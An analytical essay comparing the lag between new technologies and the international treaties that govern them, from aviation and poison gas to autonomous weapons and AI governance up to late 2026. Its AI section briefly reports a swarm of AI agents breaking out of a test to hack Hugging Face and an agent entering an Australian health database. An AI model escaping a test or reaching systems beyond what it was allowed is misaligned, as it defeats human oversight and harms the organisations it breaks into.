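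Several great powers declined to continue the temporary 1899 ban once they thought they would be good at bombing from the air. Outdated wording doesn't explain this failure, because the text covered balloons and "other new methods of a similar nature", a reasonable description of an aeroplane. The ban was also simple and complete, the kind that Scharre and Lamberth think works best. They suggest that arms control for aircraft might have succeeded if states had banned the weapon entirely instead of regulating its use, but the 1899 ban already covered all bombing from the air.

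The 1907 Hague conference forbade the bombardment of undefended towns "by whatever means", which covered aircraft without naming them. Delegates had taken the idea from land warfare, where an army has no need to shell a town it can simply walk into. A bomber crew can't occupy a town, and the delegates did not foresee how hard it would be to defend one against air attack. The rule therefore depended on an assumption about technology, even though it mentioned no technical detail. In the First World War, Germany carried out 51 airship raids and 27 aeroplane raids on Britain, killing about 1,400 people.

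The 1899 ban may have made later rules easier to agree on, but the link is faint. A commission of jurists drafted rules for air warfare in 1923. No state adopted them, but the League of Nations invoked them when it condemned the bombing of cities in Spain and China. States did not agree on detailed treaty rules for air attacks on land targets until June 8, 1977, 65.6 years after Gavotti's flight and long after bombing had destroyed cities across Europe and Japan. The argument that the early ban helped is also hard to disprove, because if every later rule counts in favour of an early one, no early rule can ever be shown to have failed. A proper test would examine whether states take longer to agree on rules for weapons that had no early rule.

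### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. On November 15, 2013, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to discuss such weapons, and experts first met in Geneva in May 2014. In 2019 members endorsed eleven nonbinding guiding principles. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted negotiations on a treaty to begin by the end of 2026.

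The CCW's 128 members met again in November 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed starting negotiations. About 100 states supported binding rules. Early on November 21, 13.0 years after the first decision, the conference instead agreed to two more years of talks and left open whether the result would be binding.

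The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, cites a Politico report in which two European Union diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey also resisted. The diplomats were anonymous and had an interest in the outcome, so their account is weaker evidence than the open opposition of Russia and the United States. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week. The United States proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines.

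The CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, followed the drafting through the last night. According to his account, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), the majority first planned to negotiate a binding protocol. By Friday night, the plan was for an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the text said only that states would "elaborate" an instrument, and it no longer mentioned prohibitions.

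The consensus rule matters much more when a powerful member wants to keep the weapon under discussion. Løvold blames the rule, and it clearly gave Russia the power to block agreement, but the same convention adopted the laser ban by consensus in 1995, nine years after the first proposal. By then the United States had just abandoned its blinding lasers. By contrast, the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, a month before the Geneva conference.

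### Whether the chance has closed

A rule on autonomous weapons agreed now would come after their first use. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reports that fighters have already used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, though a person may still have picked the targets. Libya in March 2020 is a better candidate for first use. A UN panel of experts reported a year later that forces there had hunted retreating fighters with drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, although it did not establish that any drone had killed somebody on its own. Some would date first use much earlier. Since 1980 American warships have carried the Phalanx, a gun that can shoot down incoming missiles without a sailor approving each shot.

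Activists told ABC News that armed drones able to strike independently had appeared in select instances but had not been widely deployed. On Renic's scale, these weapons are new and still rare. If a rule counts as pre-emptive when it comes before wide use, states could still agree one, though probably not for much longer.

When blinding lasers went on sale in 1995, governments that had been indifferent began to take the problem seriously, and states agreed a ban within the year. Autonomous drones became practical several years ago, but the main military powers only grew keener to keep them. A weapon becoming practical seems to help efforts to ban it when governments had doubted the threat was real, but it can hinder them when armies want the weapon.

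The wording would also be difficult. A doctor can recognise a blinding injury, but autonomy is a way of choosing a target, and nobody can tell from a crater whether a person made the choice. Scharre and Lamberth note that a "smart" missile may look the same as a "dumb" one, and that a state could change the software after inspectors leave. They suggest that states could limit visible features instead, for example by banning all small armed drones, autonomous or not. But this conflicts with their advice on durability. A rule on size or weight is easier to check but will become outdated, as the 400-gram limit of 1868 did, while a rule requiring human control over attacks could last for decades without anyone being able to verify it.

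Løvold wants supporters of a treaty to leave the CCW and negotiate elsewhere, as states did for the 1997 ban on antipersonnel landmines. Renic argued for the ICRC in 2019 that a treaty could do much to stigmatise these weapons even without the United States and Russia. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whom Scharre and Lamberth cite, doubts that a ban can count as successful if the states that make or use the weapon stay out. The landmine treaty gives some support to both views. It stigmatised the weapon in much of the world, but five members that border Russia, including Poland and Finland, left it in 2025 and 2026 because they wanted mines again.

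The CCW's experts are due to report in 2028. If members agreed a binding protocol that November, it would come 8.7 years after the reported attacks in Libya, compared with the 10.2 years between Ypres and the Geneva Protocol.

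## Why some gaps are short and others long

Nuclear energy, aviation and poison gas are a small sample, and war shaped the rules for all three. States also signed treaties on the telegraph, radio and ozone-depleting chemicals, which mattered more to trade and the environment. The gaps for these also depend heavily on which dates one picks.

### Telegraph, radio and the ozone layer

Samuel Morse opened his telegraph line between Washington and Baltimore on May 24, 1844. Twenty states signed the International Telegraph Convention in Paris on May 17, 1865, 21 years later. The union they founded is now the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. The gap is 28 years if counted from 1837, which ITU gives as the year of the first electric telegraph.

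The telegraph's 21-year gap is much shorter if regional agreements count. ITU's *Pre-1865 International Telegraph Agreements* dates the first truly international telegraph treaty, between Prussia and Austria, to October 3, 1849. Those two states formed a union with Bavaria and Saxony on July 25, 1850, 6.2 years after Morse's line opened. France and three neighbours founded a second union in 1855. By 1858 Europe had several overlapping conventions, and a single telegram could fall under more than one. So for most of those 21 years, states already had telegraph treaties and were slowly merging them.

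Guglielmo Marconi demonstrated wireless telegraphy in London in 1896. Germany called a preliminary conference on it in 1903, and states signed the first International Radiotelegraph Convention in Berlin on November 3, 1906, about 10 years after the demonstration.

Chemists working for General Motors invented chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928 as a safer fluid for refrigerators. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. States adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limits the production of these chemicals, on September 16, 1987, 13.2 years after the warning and 59 years after the invention. The gap from invention is so long mainly because governments did not know about the danger for the first 46 years, and so had no reason to act.

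### Technologies that still have no treaty

A list of regime founding dates includes only technologies that got a regime. *International Nonregimes* (Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues, 2007) criticizes most comparative research on how regimes form for a similar gap. This research looks only at cases where states reached an agreement, so it has "no control groups". For example, scholars had credited networks of experts with bringing about environmental treaties, but the same kind of network has campaigned for coral reefs, and no coral reef treaty exists.

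A missing treaty is uninformative if states would gain nothing from it, as with street litter. Dimitrov and colleagues therefore count a missing regime as a case only where states could all gain from one and at least one other condition favours agreement. In some of these cases, states later reach an agreement. The researchers listed small arms as having no binding agreement in 2007, and in 2013 the UN General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty, which covers small arms exports.

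There is still no global treaty against human reproductive cloning. Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, was born in Scotland on July 5, 1996. In 2001, France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against cloning babies. Hardly any government wanted to allow that, but the United States and others insisted that the treaty also ban cloning embryos for research. The General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration on March 8, 2005.

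The regime for offensive cyber operations, in which one state attacks another's computers, is also unfinished. Security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a program that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, in June 2010. States have since endorsed voluntary norms, and they have treaties on cybercrime, but no treaty of general membership limits what their own forces may do. No such treaty limits ballistic missiles either, since the Missile Technology Control Regime is not a treaty, and none bans anti-satellite weapons, which the Soviet Union first tested successfully in 1968.

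### What the unfinished cases do to the median

A fair comparison needs one rule for every case. In the table, each gap starts with the first known instance of the kind of use that a treaty governs or would govern. It ends when states sign or adopt the next treaty on the subject that took effect and was not confined to one region. The telegraph convention barely qualifies because nearly all its signatories were European. Cloning needs an exception because nobody is known to have cloned a person. Its gap starts with Dolly the sheep.

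| Technology | Clock starts | Clock stops | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceflight | Sputnik (October 4, 1957) | Outer Space Treaty (January 27, 1967) | 9.3 |
| Radio | Marconi's demonstration (1896) | Berlin convention (November 3, 1906) | about 10 |
| Gas warfare | Ypres (April 22, 1915) | Geneva Protocol (June 17, 1925) | 10.2 |
| Aviation | Blériot's Channel crossing (July 25, 1909) | Paris Convention (October 13, 1919) | 10.2 |
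| Nuclear energy | Hiroshima (August 6, 1945) | IAEA Statute (October 23, 1956) | 11.2 |
| Telegraph | Morse's line (May 24, 1844) | Telegraph Convention (May 17, 1865) | 21.0 |
| CFCs | First sales (about 1930) | Montreal Protocol (September 16, 1987) | about 57 |
| Autonomous weapons | Reported attacks in Libya (March 2020) | None by December 5, 2026 | more than 6 |
| Offensive cyber operations | Stuxnet discovered (June 2010) | None | more than 16 |
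| Reproductive cloning | Dolly born (July 5, 1996) | None | more than 30 |
| Anti-satellite weapons | Soviet test (November 1968) | None | more than 58 |
| Ballistic missiles | First V-2 attack (September 8, 1944) | None | more than 82 |

The median gap in the seven finished cases is just over 10 years, and five of the gaps are between 9 and 12 years. This doesn't establish that treaties generally take a decade.

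Including the unfinished cases puts the median lag between 16 and 21 years, whatever happens in those cases. This excludes autonomous weapons, which provide little evidence yet because states have had less time to deal with them than any finished case took. The other four unfinished cases bring the total to eleven, so the median is the sixth-shortest lag. The five shortest are all known and under 12 years. The sixth is the telegraph's, at 21.0 years, unless states agree on a cyber treaty with a shorter lag, which would already be more than 16 years. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, gives a median of 21.0 years.

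Including unfinished cases thus raises the median lag by at least half, and may double it. But this result depends on excluding regional treaties. If they count, the telegraph's lag falls to 6.2 years, and cloning becomes a finished case with a lag of 1.5 years, because European states signed a protocol against it on January 12, 1998. The median is then between 10 and 11 years whether or not unfinished cases are included.

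Seven finished cases can prove very little. Even if they were a random sample of all the technologies that ever got a treaty, the chance that all seven fell on the same side of the true median would be 2 × (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 64, so we could be 98 per cent confident only that the median lies between 9 and 57 years. They are not a random sample, because people remember them for reasons that may be connected with how long they took. The cluster around ten years also depends partly on the choice of dates. Aviation's gap would be 15.8 years if measured from the Wright brothers, and nuclear energy's would be 22.9 years if measured to the NPT.

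The same shortage of cases limits any explanation of the gaps. Writers have proposed at least seven causes, which can combine in 128 ways if each is either present or absent. With only a dozen cases, a researcher could make almost any combination fit. A single case can still show that a cause isn't necessary or isn't enough on its own.

### Does it take a crisis?

In *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), the legal scholar Simon Chesterman gives the simplest explanation: "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis". It took the First World War to create the League of Nations and the Second to create the United Nations. He traces the IAEA to the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the taboo on chemical weapons largely to the trench warfare of the First World War.

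The hotline between Moscow and Washington fits this well, since it followed the Cuban missile crisis within months, but the Telegraph Union doesn't. Some of the states at its founding conference had fought each other the year before, but that war was not why they met. According to ITU's *The 1865 International Telegraph Conference*, the French foreign minister told delegates that the aim was to handle fast-growing traffic more rationally, and that the existing conventions no longer sufficed.

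Chesterman himself offers the Montreal Protocol as an example of swift action, but others see a crisis there too. IISD's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* names two catalysts, the research by Molina and Rowland and the discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica. The order of events only partly supports this. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* notes that states adopted the Vienna Convention, the framework for the protocol, in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their paper on the hole.

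The Vienna Convention was weak, but it let the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) start negotiating binding limits. The ozone hole probably sped up this process, which was already under way. According to UNEP, estimates of the damage had swung from year to year during the 1970s, and opponents used this to cast doubt on the whole theory. The hole was harder to dismiss because scientists could measure it.

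Stressing the word "major" would help Chesterman's claim, since a telegraph union is hardly part of the global order, but it would leave the claim resting on very few cases. The IAEA is not a strong case, because it also owed a good deal to the Soviet bomb and competition to sell reactors. Crises are also common enough that almost any treaty will have followed one within a decade or so. To test the claim, somebody would have to say in advance how large the crisis must be and how soon the institution must follow.

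A crisis alone is not enough to produce an international regime. Chesterman points to climate change, where action remains difficult even though scientists broadly agree about the danger. Stuxnet caused alarm but did not lead to a treaty. AI incidents may lead to a regime, or they may cause alarm without producing one.

### Great powers and small clubs

Robert Trager, who studies the governance of new technologies, gives more weight to power. He argues in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) that states generally don't agree on arms control that would constrain the strongest among them. The NPT fits this pattern because the two superpowers wrote a treaty that left their arsenals in place. The talks on autonomous weapons also fit, because Russia and the United States have held them back.

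Radio is a counterexample. Britain already dominated the world's sea routes and telegraph cables, and the London-based Marconi company was trying to dominate wireless too. It restricted its stations' dealings with ships that used rival equipment. The German chairman opened the 1903 conference by attacking attempts to monopolise the new technology, according to a history by George Codding excerpted by ITU. Britain and Italy led the opposition, but the conference still drafted a protocol, whose principles Codding judged to have become the basis of radio regulation. Britain signed the 1906 convention.

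Trager was writing about security, and a dispute over radio stations tests the argument less severely than one over weapons would. Still, the radio case suggests that a leading power may accept rules it dislikes if other countries could otherwise organise without it. Exclusion matters more for radio than for weapons, because a station is less useful if it can't exchange messages with half the world's ships, while a treaty among other countries doesn't make a bomb less destructive.

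Gaps may also be shorter when fewer states hold the technology. Scharre and Lamberth argue that arms control is more feasible when fewer countries have to agree. In the 1960s only the Soviet Union and the United States could do much in space, which helps explain how quickly they finished the Outer Space Treaty.

International regimes often fail to form even when few countries have the technology. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, and the Baruch Plan still failed. Tactical nuclear weapons, which have a shorter range and are meant for use in or near a battle, are another example. The United States and Russia hold nearly all of them. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, the American and Soviet governments each promised separately to withdraw or destroy many of theirs. Dimitrov and colleagues record that neither declared how many it had, and that neither promise was legally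 binding. Soviet officials had been preparing to propose formal talks, but they dropped that plan and went along with the American offer. The promises gave both sides some of the benefits of a treaty immediately, without having to negotiate inspections.

### Useful weapons

Scharre and Lamberth think a weapon's military value matters most in whether states want to control it. Blinding lasers, which armies hardly needed, fit their view. Trager adds that chemical and biological weapons were easier to ban because some powerful countries thought they had better weapons available. This also made it less necessary to check whether others complied.

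But states have sometimes limited weapons they valued highly. In February 1922 the five main naval powers agreed in Washington to limit their battleships, then the core of any great navy. Each wanted to avoid an expensive building race that might leave it no safer. A weapon's usefulness can therefore make states want to limit it, provided the limit binds their rivals equally. Military value also doesn't explain every long gap, since cloning has none and still lacks a worldwide treaty after 30 years.

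### Why arms control is rare

Limiting weapons could save states money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that states don't negotiate more limits because inspectors may see too much, as Soviet leaders feared in 1946. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state can always prove its honesty by letting inspectors in.

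Their model has two states. One might arm in secret, and the other watches. A deal that relies only on the watcher's own spies and satellites can hold if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon within one period, and τ is the chance that the watcher detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two parties save by having a deal, and G is what a cheat gains by getting the weapon, compared with being punished. k is the cost of the effort, and δ measures how much the future matters. The left side is the cheat's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

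As an invented example, suppose that the effort costs nothing and that success would be worth three times what the deal saves. If a secret programme has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, the watcher needs at least a 22 per cent chance of catching it. If the chance of success doubles to 20 per cent and nothing else changes, the watcher needs at least a 50 per cent chance.

When spies and satellites aren't enough to tell whether a state is arming, that state has to reveal enough to reassure the state watching it, but not so much that the watcher would rather use the information to attack or to build up its own forces. If reassuring the watcher takes more openness than the other state can safely allow, no deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman show that without this conflict between transparency and security, some deal would always be available, however tempting it was to cheat.

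Arms control between the world wars supports them. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers were enough to check the naval limits. Checking limits on aircraft and soldiers would have needed inspectors, because factories could switch from airliners to bombers and conscription could enlarge an army quickly. Britain refused inspections partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and it did not want France, which relied on its help, to find out. This also helps explain why the plans to internationalise aircraft failed.

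Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern in the Cold War. The superpowers failed to agree to freeze their missile forces in 1964 but reached similar limits in SALT I, after satellites had made silos easy to count. Missiles on mobile launchers were harder to track. In talks from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded "anytime, anywhere" inspections, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor could show whether a missile coming out was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

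Of their examples, Iraq had the worst consequences. After 1991, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security service that had hidden his weapons programmes. The same service protected him, and the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him. He obstructed the inspectors even after he had suspended the programmes, and American officials took this as proof that he was hiding weapons.

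The Biological Weapons Convention is harder to explain this way, because it has no inspectorate even though a state can easily hide such weapons. Coe and Vaynman's model allows for this if governments saw little to gain by cheating. That may be true of the United States, which had already given up its biological weapons, but not of the Soviet Union, which had a secret programme. The explanation also risks being circular if we judge the temptation to cheat by whether states signed. Anti-satellite weapons pose the opposite problem, because states still have no treaty banning tests that destroy satellites, even though other countries can usually track the debris and so could check a ban fairly easily.

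In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. She argues that political upheaval can create an opening for agreement. A government that is sure its rival would cheat won't negotiate, but when a new leader or a domestic crisis makes it less sure, a deal with strict inspections becomes worth trying. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise fits this account, and Stalin's death, nine months before Eisenhower proposed the IAEA, may fit it too.

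### Trade and ready-made institutions

Commerce gives states a different reason to agree, because common rules can benefit everyone without anyone giving up a weapon. Borders slowed the telegraph, for example. In ITU's account, a French clerk at Strasbourg in 1852 wrote out each telegram from Paris by hand and passed it to a colleague from Baden, who translated it into German and sent it on. The 1865 telegraph convention set common charges in French francs and required members to use Morse code.

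Even when businesses would benefit from common rules, governments may disagree about whose rules to adopt. Competition law, which restrains monopolies and price-fixing, is an example. A League of Nations report described the problem in 1927, and businesses that merge across borders would gain from a single set of rules, but there is still no worldwide treaty. Dimitrov and colleagues blame a difference between American law, which works mainly through the courts, and European law, which works through administrative agencies. Each side would like a common system as long as the other side changes its law. Governments had a similar problem with air routes in 1944.

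An existing international body can shorten the gap by years. Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876, and the Telegraph Union adopted the first rules for international calls about nine years later, in 1885, according to ITU. States had needed more than twice as long for the telegraph. The Montreal Protocol came only 2.5 years after the Vienna Convention gave UNEP the task of preparing it.

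An existing international body can shorten the gap by hosting the talks, but its voting rules can cancel this advantage, as the consensus rule has done in the talks on autonomous weapons. Such a host is not always necessary. The Telegraph Union already existed in 1903, but ITU notes that it did not organise that year's radio conference, and the separate talks still led to a treaty within about three years.

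### What a technology's speed changes

Most of these causes have little to do with how fast a technology develops. Whether it develops quickly or slowly, leading powers may want rules for it, traders may need common standards, and a suitable organisation may or may not exist. Speed also does not determine a technology's military value or whether a more cooperative government comes to power. Among the finished cases, the lag was longest for CFCs, which changed very little between 1930 and 1974, and shortest for rockets, which improved enormously in the decade after Sputnik.

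Speed affects whether states can check compliance. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the sooner a secret effort is likely to succeed, the more reliably others must be able to detect it. They also expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships of similar importance, because a warship is large and looks nothing like a civilian product. Vaynman and Volpe observe in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states don't want to lose the valuable civilian ones.

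Fast development can also increase the number of states that must agree. If a technology spreads during negotiations, a bargain between two governments may become one among twenty. Nuclear weapons had begun to spread in this way by the 1960s, which worried both superpowers enough that they cooperated on the NPT. The spread of a technology can therefore hasten a treaty, if the first countries to have it still think they can stop others from getting it.

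## What states have set up for AI, and when

AI is another unfinished case, because no treaty on it was in force on December 5, 2026. But states have taken smaller steps since 2019. Whether those steps came quickly depends on which date counts as the breakthrough, and AI has no single obvious date like August 6, 1945, for nuclear weapons.

### When did AI arrive?

One candidate for the date of the AI breakthrough is September 30, 2012, when a program built by three researchers at the University of Toronto won an annual contest in recognising objects in photographs. Its error rate was 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. The program was a neural network, which learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules, and its margin of victory led most of the field to take up the method. Counting from this date assumes that a regime for AI covers all uses of neural networks,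 including face recognition and self-driving cars. Like the Wright brothers' flight, the contest win was a first demonstration and gave governments little to regulate.

Another possible starting date is June 12, 2017, when eight researchers, most of them at Google, published *Attention Is All You Need*. The paper described the transformer, the design that made large language models possible. Choosing this date assumes that we should count from a discovery, like counting from the splitting of uranium in 1938 for nuclear energy. But physicists saw within months that fission might make a bomb, whereas the transformer's inventors tested it mainly on translation, and their results gave governments no reason to negotiate.

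The third possible starting date is November 30, 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes text on request. It had an estimated 100 million users within about two months, and its release is the closest thing to a date when AI came into wide use. Counting from this date assumes that states needed to respond once the public had general-purpose AI, rather than when researchers first learned how to build it.

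Speeches at the United Nations support using the third date, ChatGPT's release. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, compared with five in September 2022, two months before the release. So hardly any national leader mentioned AI there ten years after the Toronto result and five after the transformer paper. ChatGPT is therefore a sensible starting point for AI for much the same reason as Hiroshima is for nuclear energy, though the parallel isn't exact, since governments had already adopted two sets of AI principles before ChatGPT came out. Leaders can also mention AI without committing to anything, so the count measures attention and not willingness to accept rules.

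For a regime to keep AI under human control, the lag might have to be counted from an even later date. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. If we count from that incident, nearly everything in the table below was pre-emptive. The last three columns give the founding lags in years.

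| Step | Date | What it obliges states to do | From the 2012 contest | From the 2017 paper | From ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles | May 22, 2019 | Nothing in law | 6.6 | 1.9 | −3.5 |
| UNESCO recommendation | November 23, 2021 | Nothing beyond reporting on progress | 9.1 | 4.4 | −1.0 |
| Bletchley summit opens | November 1, 2023 | Nothing in law | 11.1 | 6.4 | 0.9 |
| EU AI Act in force | August 1, 2024 | Apply and enforce it within the EU | 11.8 | 7.1 | 1.7 |
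| Council of Europe convention opened | September 5, 2024 | Protect human rights where AI is used, once in force | 11.9 | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| UN panel and dialogue created | August 26, 2025 | Nothing | 12.9 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| UN panel's first report | July 1, 2026 | Nothing | 13.8 | 9.1 | 3.6 |
| US–China incident channel announced | September 26, 2026 | Nothing in law | 14.0 | 9.3 | 3.8 |

### Principles and summits

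The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental principles on AI in 2019. Forty-two governments endorsed them, promising among other things to promote AI that is transparent, secure and accountable. A month later, the G20, which unlike the OECD includes China and Russia, adopted principles based on them.

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, followed in 2021 with a longer recommendation on the ethics of AI. The United States was not a member of UNESCO at the time. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the recommendation the first widely adopted global standard on the subject. UNESCO later added a method for governments to assess whether they are ready to develop AI responsibly.

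Both texts came before ChatGPT, but that is weak evidence of foresight. They are broad enough to cover almost any software that makes decisions about people, and governments could endorse them without changing any law. Similarly, the delegates of 1899 found it easy to renounce gas shells that no army possessed.

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023, 11 months after ChatGPT's release. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and its main rival, China, signed a declaration there. They accepted that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, could cause catastrophic harm, deliberately or by accident, and they promised to keep meeting. The atomic declaration of November 1945 came only three months after Hiroshima, but only the United States, Britain and Canada made it.

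Later summits took place in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement in Paris in February 2025, so the meetings did not steadily add commitments.

### One treaty and one regional law

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. Its convention on AI is the first treaty on the subject meant to bind states. States that join must ensure that public authorities use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also address the risks from private companies' use of AI, but each can choose how.

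The declarations listed in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* show that members have room to decide how the treaty applies to companies. Norway will apply the convention's main principles to them, and the EU will do so through its AI Act, while Ukraine promised only "other appropriate measures". The treaty does not cover national defence, and members need not apply it to work that protects their national security, so much of what worries governments about frontier AI falls outside it.

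By October 2026, 20 states and the European Union had signed the Council of Europe's AI convention. The states included the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but not China, Russia or India. Only the EU had ratified it, on May 15, 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, and according to eucrim, a journal on European criminal law, at least three must come from Council of Europe member states. Because the EU is not a member state, at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from countries that are.

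The convention takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification, according to the Council of Europe. If the fifth ratification came in December 2026, the convention would start to bind its members on April 1, 2027, 4.3 years after ChatGPT's release.

The 1.8 years between ChatGPT's release and the treaty's opening for signature also make the negotiators look slightly faster than they were. The Council of Europe had begun preparatory work in 2019, so the negotiators, like the drafters of the Paris Convention of 1919, had earlier work to build on.

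The EU's AI Act is a regional law, not a treaty, but it is the only broad set of AI rules that already binds companies in many countries, including those outside the EU that sell there. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. Legislators were still negotiating it when ChatGPT appeared, and they added rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had the power to evaluate these models and fine their makers.

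That makes the Commission the closest thing to an international inspectorate for AI. EURATOM's nuclear inspections in Western Europe are a precedent for such a regional body. But the Commission can't inspect on behalf of the rest of the world, and the Act doesn't cover AI used only for military purposes.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

In September 2024 the UN's members agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The General Assembly set up both without a vote on August 26, 2025. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members over American objections. Both deal only with non-military AI.

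The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on July 1, 2026, five days before the first dialogue opened in Geneva. Its central warning is that current safeguards can't keep up with the growth in AI's capabilities. The panel also describes Collingridge's dilemma: governments need evidence to make good rules, but may find it is too late to act once the evidence is clear. The panel's next annual report is due before the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

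The panel can't demand information from a company or tell a government what to do, but it can give governments facts. It did so in September, when it described the Hugging Face attack less than three months after it happened, just as the General Assembly was opening. Nobody could give governments a similar report on the gas attacks of 1915.

### The Security Council meets on frontier AI

On September 23, 2026, the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI, including the possibility that people lose control of it. The Council had first discussed AI in July 2023. France, which held the presidency that month, convened the 2026 meeting and argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, which would put it within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. On the same day, Australia's prime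 minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

Of the two leading AI powers, the United States rejected international controls and China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. He also said that rapid progress was not a reason to pause, Shang and Tan (2026) report in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, written for China's state news agency Xinhua.

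The contrast is probably smaller in practice. Fu Cong, the Chinese ambassador, asked countries to work together and to give development and security equal weight, but he did not offer to limit any Chinese model. Russia's delegate wanted people to keep control of AI but thought each state should decide how. The United States and Russia can both veto Security Council resolutions, so the Council is unlikely to impose international controls while they hold these views.

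Some of the invited speakers asked for more than the US government would accept. The invited speakers included executives from three AI companies, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks.

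Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted systems that would let states evaluate frontier models and verify one another's claims. These executives have a commercial interest in rules that bind their competitors too, but verification would open their own companies to outside scrutiny.

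### A warning channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China also discussed AI between themselves, at a meeting of officials in Geneva on May 14, 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Under President Trump, the two countries moved the subject into their trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the two sides held their first AI dialogue within those talks at a recent round in the United States.

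Xi made a state visit to the United States from September 23 to 25, 2026. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that American officials announced plans for an AI incident line before he and Trump met, but that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. On September 26, both governments issued statements that they would set up a channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports no signed text for the channel, although the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on communication between their armed forces. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the next round of the AI dialogue would be in November.

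It is unclear whether that round took place. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reported in Chinese on November 11 that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told an American audience that the government had begun work on a new round (*美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话*, 2026). On November 17, EconoTimes still described the talks as due (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

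Bessent said the channel should let either side promptly warn the other of a serious incident, and that the two governments were still setting it up. EconoTimes noted that neither had explained who would staff it or what would happen after a warning. The 1963 hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union was working 71 days after they signed the agreement to create it. December 5 is 70 days after the AI channel was announced, so the channel isn't late by that standard, but the hotline agreement had already specified the equipment.

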